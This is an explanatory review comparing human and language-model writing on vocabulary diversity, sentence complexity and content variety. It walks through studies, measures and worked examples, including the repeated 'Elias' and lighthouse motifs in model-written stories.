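A model can score higher without knowing or using more distinct words overall. In a stretch of 50 words, many of the repeated ones are function words, such as "the" and "of", which mark grammar more than meaning. A writer who packs sentences with nouns and adjectives needs fewer function words and so repeats less, even with a small vocabulary. The news rewrites show signs of this. Their average word was 7.61% less frequent in English than the average word in the originals. A few very common words dominate such an average, so the rewrites probably contained fewer of them.

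### How much length can explain

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek models write machine learning papers, and make up the experimental results, on the same topics as 100 human papers submitted to a major conference. Distinct words made up 43.21% of the average model paper and 25.98% of the average human one. This share, called the type-token ratio, is higher in shorter texts, and the model papers averaged about 4,615 words against 5,548 for the human ones, so length may explain part of the difference.

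Heaps' law gives a rough correction for length. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the human papers to the length of the model papers would raise their ratio from 0.260 to about 0.285, still far below 0.432. Without assuming the law, the ratio could rise to at most 0.312, which would happen if the last 933 words of every human paper introduced no new words. Length therefore accounts for less than a third of the gap, and probably for about a seventh. Multiplying the ratios by the lengths gives about 1,990 different words in the model papers and about 1,440 in the human papers, even though the human papers were longer.

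Part of the remaining gap may come from how the researchers extracted the text. Sentences averaged 12 words in the human papers and 9 in the model papers, which is very short for academic prose. The program probably counted pieces of formulas and tables as sentences, and formulas repeat the same few symbols. If the human papers had more formulas, their ratio would be lower for reasons unrelated to vocabulary.

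In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of Hindi, most models used more different words than people but had lower type-token ratios. Results like these are hard to interpret without the text lengths, because longer model texts would produce both differences. Zanotto and Aroyehun's 2024 study found the opposite pattern, probably because the human texts were longer.

### Evidence for a richer human vocabulary

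One of the best-known findings that people use a more varied vocabulary comes from a study of news writing. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with versions that six base models from 2023 generated by continuing from the headline and the first three words. The human paragraphs had "more variety of vocabulary". People today use instruction-tuned models, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

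Gude and colleagues repeated the experiment with articles from 2025 and instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4o. They report that the newer models have less lexical diversity than both journalists and the 2023 models. They measured the diversity of "lexical types", which are detailed grammatical classes, such as verbs that take a noun as their object. A hundred different verbs of this class would count as one type. On this measure, the 2023 models were more diverse than the journalists, although Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues had found the journalists' vocabulary more varied. The decline in newer models is a finding about grammar and doesn't contradict the results on MATTR and MTLD.

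Miletić and Falk's study of scientific writing, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), is harder to dismiss because it compares two versions of the same passage. They took 3,000 passages from papers on language technology published in 2022, before researchers could have used ChatGPT to write them. They then had GPT-3.5 revise each passage using one of ten prompts, such as "Please polish the following text", collected from colleagues and students who use them to improve their own writing. With a statistical model, they estimated how well each of 24 features distinguished the originals from GPT-3.5's versions when the other features were held constant. The originals tended to have a higher Simpson's index and more varied verbs, which Miletić and Falk interpret as greater lexical diversity. They add that the pattern is "not entirely consistent", and GPT-3.5's versions had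 higher entropy.

Simpson's index can be defined in two ways, which could explain part of the inconsistency. If the software computed the chance that two words are the same, the originals' higher score would mean that they repeated words more. That would agree with their lower entropy and with the study's finding that they contained more function words. The finding about verbs would still suggest that people use a more varied vocabulary.

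The largest difference in favor of people comes from counting the different words in a whole collection. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared 8 million words of human text with 8 million words by a variety of models. The human texts contained 122,758 different words, more than two and a half times the 46,260 in the model texts. Length can't explain the difference, because the collections are the same size.

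The human texts also repeated fewer phrases. The table shows what share of all the sequences of each length were different from one another:

| Sequence | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 25.5% | 16.5% |
| Three words | 65.6% | 47.3% |
| Four words | 88.7% | 68.8% |

The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the model texts and 870 times in the human ones.

Some of the difference in single words may have little to do with word choice. Every misspelling counts as a new word, and people misspell more than models do. Massaro checked for this by leaving out everything that occurred only once. The model texts still relied more heavily on their most common words and phrases, but Massaro didn't report how large the two vocabularies were after this step. Massaro also picked the human texts at random rather than matching them to the model texts by topic, and a collection that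 covers more subjects will contain more names and technical terms.

### Few repeats nearby, many repeats far away

Individual model texts can have a more varied vocabulary than individual human texts, even when a collection of human texts has a more varied vocabulary overall. Suppose a model writes "Quiet rivers carried seven boats" and "Seven quiet boats carried rivers", while a person writes "The dog saw the cat" and "My boss sold my car". Each model sentence has a type-token ratio of 1 because it repeats no words, and each human sentence has a ratio of 0.8 because it repeats one. But the two model sentences together use only five different words, while the two human sentences use eight.

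If this is how real texts differ, models should do better over short stretches of text and people over long ones. Most of the results follow that order:

| Study | Stretch of text | More varied |
|---|---|---|
| Kendro and colleagues | 50 words within an essay | Models |
| Cekini and colleagues | About 100 words within a news article | Model |
| Li and colleagues | Research paper of about 5,000 words | Models |
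| Massaro | Memoir, 31,000 words | Person |
| Alsadhan | 300 poems counted together | People |
| Massaro | Collection of 8 million words | People |

The memoir row compares the beginning of *The Education of Henry Adams*, by the American historian, with *The Inner Life of an AI*, a 2022 book that Forrest Xiao assembled from ChatGPT's answers to his prompts. Adams used 4,666 different words and ChatGPT 2,316. In Adams's text, 98.9% of the four-word sequences were distinct, against 75.6% in ChatGPT's, where the phrase "despite these challenges" occurs 16 times. This result fits the idea that models avoid repeating a word within a few sentences but reuse the same words and phrases over many pages. It doesn't fit a simple contrast between single texts and collections, because a book is a single text. The case is weak evidence on its own, since Adams was an exceptional writer and the model is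 four years old.

The table doesn't show whether people use a more varied vocabulary, because its rows differ in genre, in the age of the models and in who the human writers were. A proper test would calculate both kinds of measure on the same texts. Roongta and colleagues come closest to this. They measured MTLD, but also had each model do every task up to ten times and checked how often its answers opened with the same five words. About 92% of Mistral Large's answers to a typical task shared their opening, compared with about 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which repeated itself least. Yet Mistral Large's MTLD was average for the models, and so higher than people's. Its vocabulary was varied within each answer even though it kept reusing the same openings. The study didn't have people repeat a task, so it doesn't show whether they would repeat their openings less.

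The verbs in Miletić and Falk's scientific passages remain an exception. The passages are short, so the model's versions should have had more varied vocabulary than the human ones, but their verbs were not more varied. The model's age might explain this. Kendro and colleagues mention a study of marketing stories in which GPT-3.5's vocabulary was less diverse than people's and GPT-4's was more diverse. They also note that older models often scored below people in earlier research. Yet in their own study, GPT-3.5 scored above every group of people, so the type of writing, or the effort people put into it, must matter as well.

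## Do people write simpler or more complex sentences?

Whether people write simpler or more complex sentences than language models depends on the text. The best-known studies conclude that people write simpler sentences, but the difference they found is small and depends on how one accounts for sentence length. A 2026 comparison of summaries found that people wrote the more complex sentences. Other research from 2026 suggests that the newest models overuse constructions that readers find hard, some of which shorten sentences.

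### How to measure a sentence

The sentence "I know people who like dogs that chase cats" is enough to show how two common measures work. A parser produces these links:

| Word | Depends on | Level | Distance in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | (none) | 1 | |
| I | know | 2 | 1 |
| people | know | 2 | 1 |
| like | people | 3 | 2 |
| who | like | 4 | 1 |
| dogs | like | 4 | 1 |
| chase | dogs | 5 | 2 |
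| that | chase | 6 | 1 |
| cats | chase | 6 | 1 |

The sentence's dependency depth is therefore six. *Dependency length* is the distance between a word and the word it depends on, so it is 1 when the two words are next to each other. The eight distances in the table add up to 10, which gives an average of 1.25.

"Sadly, Anna never gave Tom her old keys back" also has nine words, but most of them depend directly on "gave", so there are only three levels. The average distance is 2.4, nearly twice as high, because "Sadly", "keys" and "back" are all several words away from "gave". The sentence about dogs is more complex by depth, while the sentence about keys is more complex by dependency length. Both properties can make reading harder, because deep sentences often contain clauses inside clauses, and with long dependencies readers have to remember one word until they reach the other.

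Two other measures can also give conflicting results. *Subordination* is the use of clauses that depend on another clause, as in "The council rejected the plan because it cost too much". *Noun-phrase density* is the number of modifiers attached to each noun. "The council's rejection of the costly road plan angered local shop owners" has no subordinate clause, but its noun phrases are dense. Turning clauses into noun phrases lowers subordination and raises noun-phrase density.

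Some researchers instead use a combined score, such as *syntactic simplicity* from Coh-Metrix, a program that estimates how hard a text is to read. The score rises when sentences are shorter, have fewer words before the main verb, or are more alike in structure. It therefore mixes complexity with variety, and a text can score as simple partly because its sentence structure is repetitive.

### The evidence that people write more simply

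In their 2024 study of texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and arXiv, Zanotto and Aroyehun found that human texts had a lower average depth than texts by ChatGPT, Cohere, davinci and Dolly, but did not differ from texts by the fifth model, BLOOMz. The depths of human and model texts overlapped almost completely. Zanotto and Aroyehun suggest that people keep their sentences simple because complex ones take mental effort to build, a limit models don't have. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the result for BLOOMz, which has no human memory limits either.

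Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with the output of six base models. They found that the journalists used shorter *constituents*, which are groups of words that function as a unit, such as "the old dog by the door". The journalists' dependency distances were also "more optimized", meaning that linked words were closer together than expected for sentences of that length. But their dependencies were longer on average than those of every model except Falcon, because the journalists wrote longer sentences. Whether their syntax counts as simpler therefore depends on whether we adjust the distances for sentence length.

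The same question of sentence length arises in Zanotto and Aroyehun's larger 2025 study. They conclude that human texts have simpler syntax, but their averages are mixed. The human texts average 6.83 levels of depth. Of the 34 combinations of model and decoding setting, 20 average higher and 14 average lower. GPT-4 is among the lower ones, at 6.54 under greedy decoding. ChatGPT is also slightly lower than the human texts, at 6.70 and 6.75, although it was higher in the 2024 study. The choice of texts can therefore reverse the result even for models with the same name.

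Some of the high averages come from settings that nobody would choose for real writing. Under greedy decoding without a repetition penalty, GPT-2 and the base versions of Mistral and MPT got stuck in loops, with average depths of 16.59, 10.94 and 9.46. Repetition penalties also distort the results. With sampling, a penalty raised the average length of MPT's sentences from 21 words to 47, probably because it made the model less likely to use another period. Across all 34 settings, the average depth is 7.51, well above the human average of 6.83. Without the three settings that looped and the twelve with a repetition penalty, the average is 6.76, slightly below the human one.

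### Depth at the same sentence length

Zanotto and Aroyehun associate simple syntax with people, which seems odd if GPT-4's sentences are shallower than people's. They base this conclusion mainly on a logistic classifier, a program that uses the ten features to estimate the probability that a person, rather than a model, wrote a text. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. The coefficient for depth is negative, so if two texts are the same on the other nine features, the classifier gives the one with deeper sentences a lower probability of being human.

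One of those nine features is sentence length. Human sentences average 23.53 words, compared with 18.21 for GPT-4 under greedy decoding, and longer sentences usually have more levels. The coefficient compares depth at the same sentence length, while a simple average of depth would also reflect the difference in length.

The study's table of averages makes it possible to check roughly whether sentence length resolves the puzzle. A straight line fitted to the 19 ordinary settings rises by about 0.12 levels for each additional word. We can use this to estimate how deep a model's sentences would be if they were as long as people's:

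estimated depth = average depth + 0.12 × (23.53 − average sentence length)

For GPT-4, this gives 6.54 + 0.12 × 5.32 = 7.18, which is more than the human 6.83. Here are the results for several sources:

| Source | Sentence length (words) | Depth | Estimated depth at 23.53 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.53 | 6.83 | 6.83 |
| GPT-4, greedy | 18.21 | 6.54 | 7.18 |
| ChatGPT, greedy | 19.29 | 6.70 | 7.21 |
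| Llama 2 Chat, greedy | 23.19 | 7.08 | 7.12 |
| Mistral Chat, greedy | 23.17 | 7.17 | 7.21 |
| Mistral base, sampling | 21.29 | 6.52 | 6.79 |
| MPT base, sampling | 21.02 | 6.53 | 6.83 |

Sentence length appears to explain why GPT-4's sentences are shallower than people's. They are shorter, but deep for their length. Sentences from Llama 2 Chat and Mistral Chat are also deep for their length, with more levels than people's even though they are slightly shorter. The two base models in the table, however, write sentences about as deep as people's at the same length, so the extra depth seems to come with the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

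This calculation uses averages, and its slope of 0.12 comes from comparing models, not individual sentences. The result for GPT-4 would still hold with a smaller slope, as long as each extra word adds more than about 0.055 levels. A better test would compare human and model sentences of the same length.

The difference is also small. GPT-4's texts are an estimated 0.35 levels deeper than people's, while the average depth of human texts has a standard deviation of about 2. Even with all ten features, the classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its training data also sampled all the models' texts, including those that got stuck in loops, so part of the negative coefficient may reflect those failures.

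### Which constructions journalists and models use

A depth score doesn't show which grammatical constructions a sentence uses. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) examined these constructions using the same *New York Times* paragraphs and base models as Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues. It analyzed the sentences with the English Resource Grammar, a computer grammar that linguists have built by hand over many years. The grammar distinguishes 298 ways of combining words and phrases and can parse about 94% of well-edited English text.

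The table shows how often some of these constructions occurred in samples of 25,000 sentences:

| Construction | Example | People | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject joined to its verb phrase | "The house passed the measure" | 17,850 | 27,753 |
| Relative clause | "a vote that many have seen" | 4,929 | 6,721 |
| Clause joined to another clause | "which ones are and which ones aren't" | 45 | 105 |
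| Participial clause | "having tried that" | 1,736 | 1,116 |
| Modifying phrase set off by a comma | "his critics, mostly unnamed" | 826 | 434 |
| Nouns joined without an article | "author and commentator" | 311 | 117 |

The journalists wrote longer sentences, but the models used more full clauses, each with its own subject and verb. The journalists more often added information in reduced forms, such as a participle or a phrase between commas. The models' sentences are more complex if complexity is measured by counting clauses. But many readers would find "his critics, mostly unnamed" more sophisticated than "his critics, who were mostly unnamed", even though the second has an extra clause.

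These results may not apply to current models. Zamaraeva and colleagues studied base models from 2023, which used fewer participial clauses than the journalists. Reinhart and colleagues, however, found that models overuse participial clauses and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs, such as "rejection"). The evidence for some of the differences is also weak. When Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the frequent constructions across nine collections of text, including the *Wall Street Journal* and Wikipedia, they found no difference between people and models that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

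The journalists also used a wider range of constructions. The entropy of their constructions was 3.342, against 3.221 to 3.284 for the six models. The models' combined texts scored only 3.265, because the models favored the same constructions. But five of the six models were more diverse than the journalists in the grammatical classes of their words, such as nouns that can take a "that" clause.

Zamaraeva and colleagues then compared the grammar of twelve journalists, each with more than 100 sentences in the collection, and the models. The journalists differed more from one another than from the models, and the models differed very little among themselves. This can happen if a model writes like an average of many people. Suppose one journalist uses a relative clause in 10% of sentences, another in 30%, and a model in 20%. The journalists are 20 percentage points apart, but each is only 10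 points from the model.

There is much less text by each journalist than by each model, and small samples could produce the same pattern by chance. Zamaraeva and colleagues checked this by drawing smaller random samples from the model texts, and got similar results. If models do write like an average author, their sentences will be simpler than some people's and more complex than others', which a comparison of group averages can't show.

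### The evidence that people write more complex sentences

The strongest evidence that people write more complex sentences than language models do comes from summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The five collections included very long texts in Chinese, scientific papers summarized for the public, video presentations, and legal documents in 24 languages.

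In all five collections, the human summaries had deeper trees and more modifiers per noun. The average gap in depth ranged from 0.05 to 0.24, and the gap in modifiers from 0.04 to 0.19. The differences were statistically significant for each of the five models. They also appeared in the individual languages of the legal documents, so they are unlikely to come from a peculiarity of English.

If the gaps in depth are in levels of the tree, the largest is about a quarter of a level, which few readers would notice. Sentence length could also explain the gaps, because Liu and colleagues averaged the greatest depth in each sentence over the summary, and longer sentences would raise that average. Their measure of modifiers counts words like "the" as well as adjectives, so "the dog" has one modifier and "dogs" has none. A writer who uses more articles will score higher without describing anything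 in more detail.

Summaries may also be a special case. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources than the models' summaries, which gave their writers a reason to pack more into each sentence. The vocabulary results also suggest that summaries are unusual. The human summaries used more distinct words per 50 words than the models' did, whereas recent models had the more varied vocabulary in earlier studies of essays, emails and news rewrites. People may write unusually dense prose when they summarize, or the professionals who write such summaries may differ from the students and office workers in other studies.

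Liu and colleagues suggest that simpler syntax helps explain why readers found some model summaries more fluent. Readers rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more coherent than the human ones, but the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source. The explanation is reasonable, but the study didn't test it by changing the syntax of a summary and asking readers to rate it again.

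Research papers give a mixed result. In their comparison of 100 human machine learning papers with papers by DeepSeek models, Li and colleagues measured both dependency length and subordination:

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 11.8 | 9.3 |
| Average dependency length | 4.24 | 5.27 |
| Share of subordinate clauses | 0.0326 | 0.0233 |
| School grade needed to read the text | 11.5 | 13.3 |

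The human papers had about 40% more subordination, so they were more complex by that measure. The model papers had longer dependencies and scored nearly two grades higher on a readability formula that uses only sentence and word length. Since the models' sentences were shorter, the higher grade must come from longer words. Li and colleagues conclude that the models connect words over longer distances within a flatter structure.

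The figures for dependency length look unreliable, however. If every word in a nine-word sentence depended on the last one, the distances would run from 1 to 8 and average only 4.5. Real sentences average much less, and the human average in Zanotto and Aroyehun's 2025 study was 2.41. An average of 5.27 is therefore hard to reconcile with sentences of about nine words. The parser could have produced it by treating a few very long formulas or tables as sentences, and formulas and tables probably distorted the sentence lengths as well. The difference in subordination is easier to believe, although the same errors could affect it.

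### Constructions that slow readers down

Depth and clause counts are indirect signs of difficulty. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) instead chose features that earlier experiments had linked to slower reading or extra mental effort. In the first of two experiments, they tested whether recent models use these features more than people do.

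They collected texts from 14 models. Nine were large, recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models: a base and an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, and three versions of Olmo 3, one of them trained to reason before answering.

The texts came from three settings:

- **Chat.** Twelve models each held ten conversations, on topics such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog. Each conversation began with a fixed opening message. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then played the user and usually wrote eleven more messages.
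- **Coding.** The nine large models each looked for bugs in five real software projects and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner. Clark and colleagues analyzed only the models' final reply to each message, and left out the code.
- **Essays.** All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, for a total of 980 essays.

Clark and colleagues compared the chats with film and television subtitles, and the coding replies with posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They compared the essays with 2,934 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 on the same seven assignments. All the student essays had received one of the top two scores on a six-point scale.

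The features were:

| Feature | Example | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | "worried spreadsheets" | The next word is hard to predict |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "The deadline bites" | The subject doesn't fit the usual meaning of the verb |
| Verb made from a noun | "Spreadsheet the guest list" | The word first looks like a noun |
| Object relative clause | "the book the teacher bought" | The object comes before its verb |
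| Three or more nouns in a row | "school phone policy" | It may be unclear which nouns belong together |
| Long dependencies | "The book on the shelf by the door fell" | The reader has to remember "book" until "fell" |

Clark and colleagues separately counted object relative clauses that include "that", as in "the book that the teacher bought", and those that leave it out. They also used two measures of rare word sequences. One counts pairs of neighboring words that never occur in a reference collection. The other is *perplexity*, which is higher when a simple statistical program trained on that collection predicts each word poorly from the two before it.

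Their measure of dependency length avoids the problem with sentence length. They sorted sentences into five groups by length, from 1–5 words to 21–30 words, and left out longer ones. They averaged dependency length within each group, then combined the averages, weighting the groups by their proportions in Wikipedia for every writer.

In a hypothetical example, a person and a model both have an average distance of 2 in short sentences and 3 in long ones. If 80% of the person's links are in long sentences but only 20% of the model's are, the person's overall average is 2.8 and the model's is 2.2. Giving short and long sentences equal weight produces 2.5 for both, which correctly reflects that their average distances are the same at each length.

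In the essays, all nine large models used rare sequences of words more often than the students did, and more often gave inanimate subjects verbs meant for living things. Only the essays had a human comparison for these two features. Clark and colleagues left the students' misspellings uncorrected, but this can't explain the result for rare sequences, because a misspelled word creates new word pairs and would make the students' writing look more unusual. In conversation, most of the large models also had longer dependencies, more stacks of nouns and more object relative clauses without "that" than the subtitles did.

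These human texts aren't ideal for comparison. Subtitles record actors' speech, while chatbots often write explanations, so some of the differences would probably appear between any two people doing those tasks. The essays are a better match because the students and the models answered the same questions. But the students were children and teenagers, and the models weren't asked to write like them. Adults might use rare word sequences more often than the students did.

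**Round-trip translation** provides a comparison that doesn't need human texts. A translation program turned each model-written sentence into Japanese and then back into English, producing a paraphrase with roughly the same meaning. For example, "The deadline bites" might come back as "The deadline causes problems". If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have expressed the same thing more simply.

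In all three settings, the original text from almost all of the large models used rare word sequences more often than the paraphrases did. The same was largely true of inanimate subjects, verbs made from nouns, and object relative clauses without "that". But object relatives with "that" were more common in the paraphrases, so the models evidently tend both to use object relatives and to leave out the optional "that". Noun stacks and long dependencies were more common in the originals for chat and coding. In the essays, dependencies stayed the same or became slightly longer after translation, and the number of noun stacks changed significantly for only two models.

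A translation program tends to choose common wordings, so it would probably remove some unusual phrases from human writing too. But it doesn't make every text much more ordinary, since translation had little effect on rare word sequences in the texts by three small models, the two Llama models and the Olmo base model. Among the Olmo models, the effects of translation were larger for the instruction-tuned model than for the base model, and largest for the reasoning model, which resembled the large models. This suggests that the later stages of training make the language harder. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues tested whether rewarding a model for brevity has this effect.

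The differences were generally smaller in the essays than in chat and coding. Clark and colleagues speculate that models compress their language more as a conversation goes on, whereas each essay answered a single request. Comparing early and late replies in a conversation could test this.

These findings are compatible with the study of summaries, which measured something different. Both included Kimi K2.5. Its summaries had shallower syntax trees than people's, while its essays contained more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects than students' essays. Models can therefore write sentences that are structurally simpler than people's but harder to understand. For example, "The deadline bites" has a very simple structure, but it is harder to understand than its three words suggest.

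Recent models also differ in how strongly they show these habits. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons across the features and settings. In eight of them the 95% uncertainty ranges didn't overlap, even though each model had only ten conversations, five coding sessions and 70 essays. The difficulty of model text can evidently fall from one version to the next, so it isn't fixed by how language models work.

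## Do people range over more varied content?

In fiction, people's stories differ from one another in content more than models' stories do, even when people and models respond to the same prompts. Within a single text, people also seem to include slightly more varied content than chat models, but the usual measure doesn't distinguish rich content from rambling.

### How to score the content of a text

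The embedding of a sentence usually contains hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example:

| Sentence | Embedding |
|---|---|
| "The dog barked at the mail carrier" | (3, 4) |
| "A puppy growled at the courier" | (4, 3) |
| "Interest rates rose in March" | (4, −3) |

*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. For the lists (a, b) and (c, d), it is:

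(a × c + b × d) / (length of the first list × length of the second)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for all three sentences. The two sentences about dogs have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The first sentence and the one about interest rates have a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, while the puppy sentence and the one about interest rates have a similarity of (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28. To score a whole text, a program averages the similarities between pairs of sentences, which gives 0.41 here.

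A low average similarity means the sentences have little in common. An essay that moves from a childhood memory to a court case to a proposed law would score low, but so would a text that switches from dogs to interest rates for no reason. *LLM Review* (2026), a study of creative writing by models, notes that a wider spread of embeddings may reflect randomness rather than better writing, so it combines such scores with ratings of quality.

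### Sentences within one text

In their 2025 study of eight domains, Zanotto and Aroyehun found an average similarity of 0.30 for human texts. The table shows the scores for seven of the eleven models:

| Model | Greedy | Sampling | Sampling with repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | |
| ChatGPT | 0.38 | 0.37 | |
| Mistral Chat | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| MPT Chat | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
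| Mistral base | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| MPT base | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Zanotto and Aroyehun conclude that human writing is more semantically diverse than model writing. This holds for 24 of the 34 combinations of model and setting, where similarity is higher than in human writing. Similarity is lower in nine combinations, all from three older base models (GPT-2, Mistral and MPT).

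MPT, a base model from 2023, may score as more varied than people because base models drift off the subject. The most extreme score, a similarity of only 0.22, comes from MPT with a repetition penalty. Its type-token ratio rounds to 1.00 in texts that average 246 words, which means they almost never repeat a word, not even "the" or "of". That is practically impossible in normal English, so the texts that score as most diverse in the study are probably close to gibberish.

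Without the penalty, MPT's type-token ratio and sentence length are close to people's, so its score of 0.27 could reflect either mild drift or real variety. Coherence ratings would help settle this, but the study has none. Under ordinary sampling, the chat versions of MPT and Mistral score about 0.1 higher than the base versions, twice the gap between people and GPT-4. Training a model to chat may keep it on the subject, narrow what it writes about, or both.

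The gap between people and GPT-4 is also small compared with the differences among human texts. The published standard error for people, 0.001 after rounding, implies a standard deviation between about 0.06 and 0.17, so the two sets of texts overlap a lot despite the gap of 0.05. Human recipes were much more uniform in content than human poems or books, and GPT-4 came close to people in scientific abstracts and Reddit posts.

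The earlier study by Zanotto and Aroyehun also found that sentences within a text were less similar to each other in human texts than in model texts. By the same rough calculation as for syntactic depth, about 12% of the variation in the texts' rank order is associated with whether a person or a model wrote them. However, the human texts were much longer, which may explain some of the difference. A longer text has more pairs of sentences that are far apart, and these probably have less in common. In the 2025 study, GPT-4's texts were nearly as long as people's, so length can explain little of the gap between them.

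### Essays on the same topics

*emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a software tool for measuring diversity, compares about 800 human essays with about 800 model essays on the same topics. The average distance in meaning between two essays was almost the same, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. Another measure estimates that the human essays are as varied in meaning as 89 completely different essays would be, and the model essays as varied as 84. The human essays differed much more in style, with an average distance of 0.348, against 0.089 for the model essays.

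This is evidence against the view that human texts are always more varied in content, but the study's design makes it hard to detect a difference. Two essays on different topics will be far apart in meaning whoever wrote them, and both collections covered the same topics. If most pairs of essays were on different topics, the average mostly reflects the topics. Comparing only essays on the same topic would better show whether models keep making the same points.

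### Elias and the lighthouse

Some of the clearest repetition occurs in fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models: OLMo 7B Thinking, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model answered five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times apiece. Another model then extracted the characters' first names, their professions and the settings.

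Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven professions such as "keeper" and "clockmaker", and "lighthouse". Adding 50 more words to the list raises the share to 98%. More than half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and 56% of Claude's were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The models share a setting more than they share names. The table gives occurrences per million words:

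| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

Hamilton and Mimno also counted the 11 words in human fiction. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the model stories as in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. Among 272,600 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from one another's prompts, 0.09% mentioned a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno trace the repetition to a small part of the models' later training data.

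These comparisons show that the models' favorite words are rare in human fiction, but they don't show how often people repeat their own favorites. Nobody asked thousands of people to "write a story", and the novelists and Reddit users were working from many different ideas. Hamilton and Mimno also chose the 11 words because they were common in the model stories, and 11 words chosen the same way from a set of human stories would cover some share of those stories too. Still, it is hard to believe that half of a large group of people would choose a lighthouse.

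A bare request probably produces more repetition than a detailed one. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) asked 20 models and model variants to write stories that included five pictograms, given as images or words, in a fixed order. They mention a companion study in which the share of near-duplicate stories rose from 38% to 71% without the pictograms. Repetition also varies by topic. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors about 12 topics, the answers about time, the best-known example of repetition, were among the least varied.

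Even with the pictograms, the most common name in a typical model's stories belonged to about 21% of the named characters. In English, 18% of the named characters across the models were called Elara, while Jacob, the most common name in the US birth registry for 2008, accounted for 0.7% of names there. But a birth registry isn't directly comparable to a collection of stories, and real names can be concentrated too. María makes up 12.3% of the Spanish register, more than the 9.2% share of Leo, the models' most common name in Spanish.

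### How the stories are told

Two stories can have different names and settings but the same kind of plot. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how stories are told. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a prompt summarizing the premise of each of 10,272 published short stories. Five models then each wrote a story from every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the originals, this gave 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

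To find useful features, GPT-5.1 compared human and model versions of 100 stories and proposed questions with fixed answers, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme. After removing duplicates, Russell and colleagues had 304 features, and Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for every story. Here are some of the differences:

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
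| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The main character's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |
| The story names another work or author | 47% | 24% |

The answers place each story at a point in a space of features. The five models' stories overlap in this space, while the human stories lie mostly elsewhere. The centers of two models' stories were 4.3 apart on average, compared with 6.6 for the human center and a model's. A classifier that used only the 257 features unrelated to style scored 93.2 out of 100 at separating human from model stories.

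People's stories were also more spread out, but only by about a fifth. Their average distance from their own center was 33.2, compared with 27.4 for the models' stories. Russell and colleagues also scored how rare each story was by its distance from the most similar stories in the pool. The human story was the rarest of the six for 57.8% of the prompts, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. But the pool held five model stories for every human one, so model stories had more potential neighbors, which would make human stories look somewhat rarer even if people and models were equally varied. The rarest 1% of test stories included 42 by people and 41 by models.

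The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because no person wrote from these prompts. The human writers started from their own ideas, while the models received a summary of at most 120 words. The human stories were also about twice as long as those by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, and a longer story has more room for subplots and changes of scene. Russell and colleagues showed that their classifier works equally well on stories of matched length, but they didn't remeasure spread on them. They also compared each model's spread with that of thousands of human writers, so some of the difference may come from comparing one writer with many.

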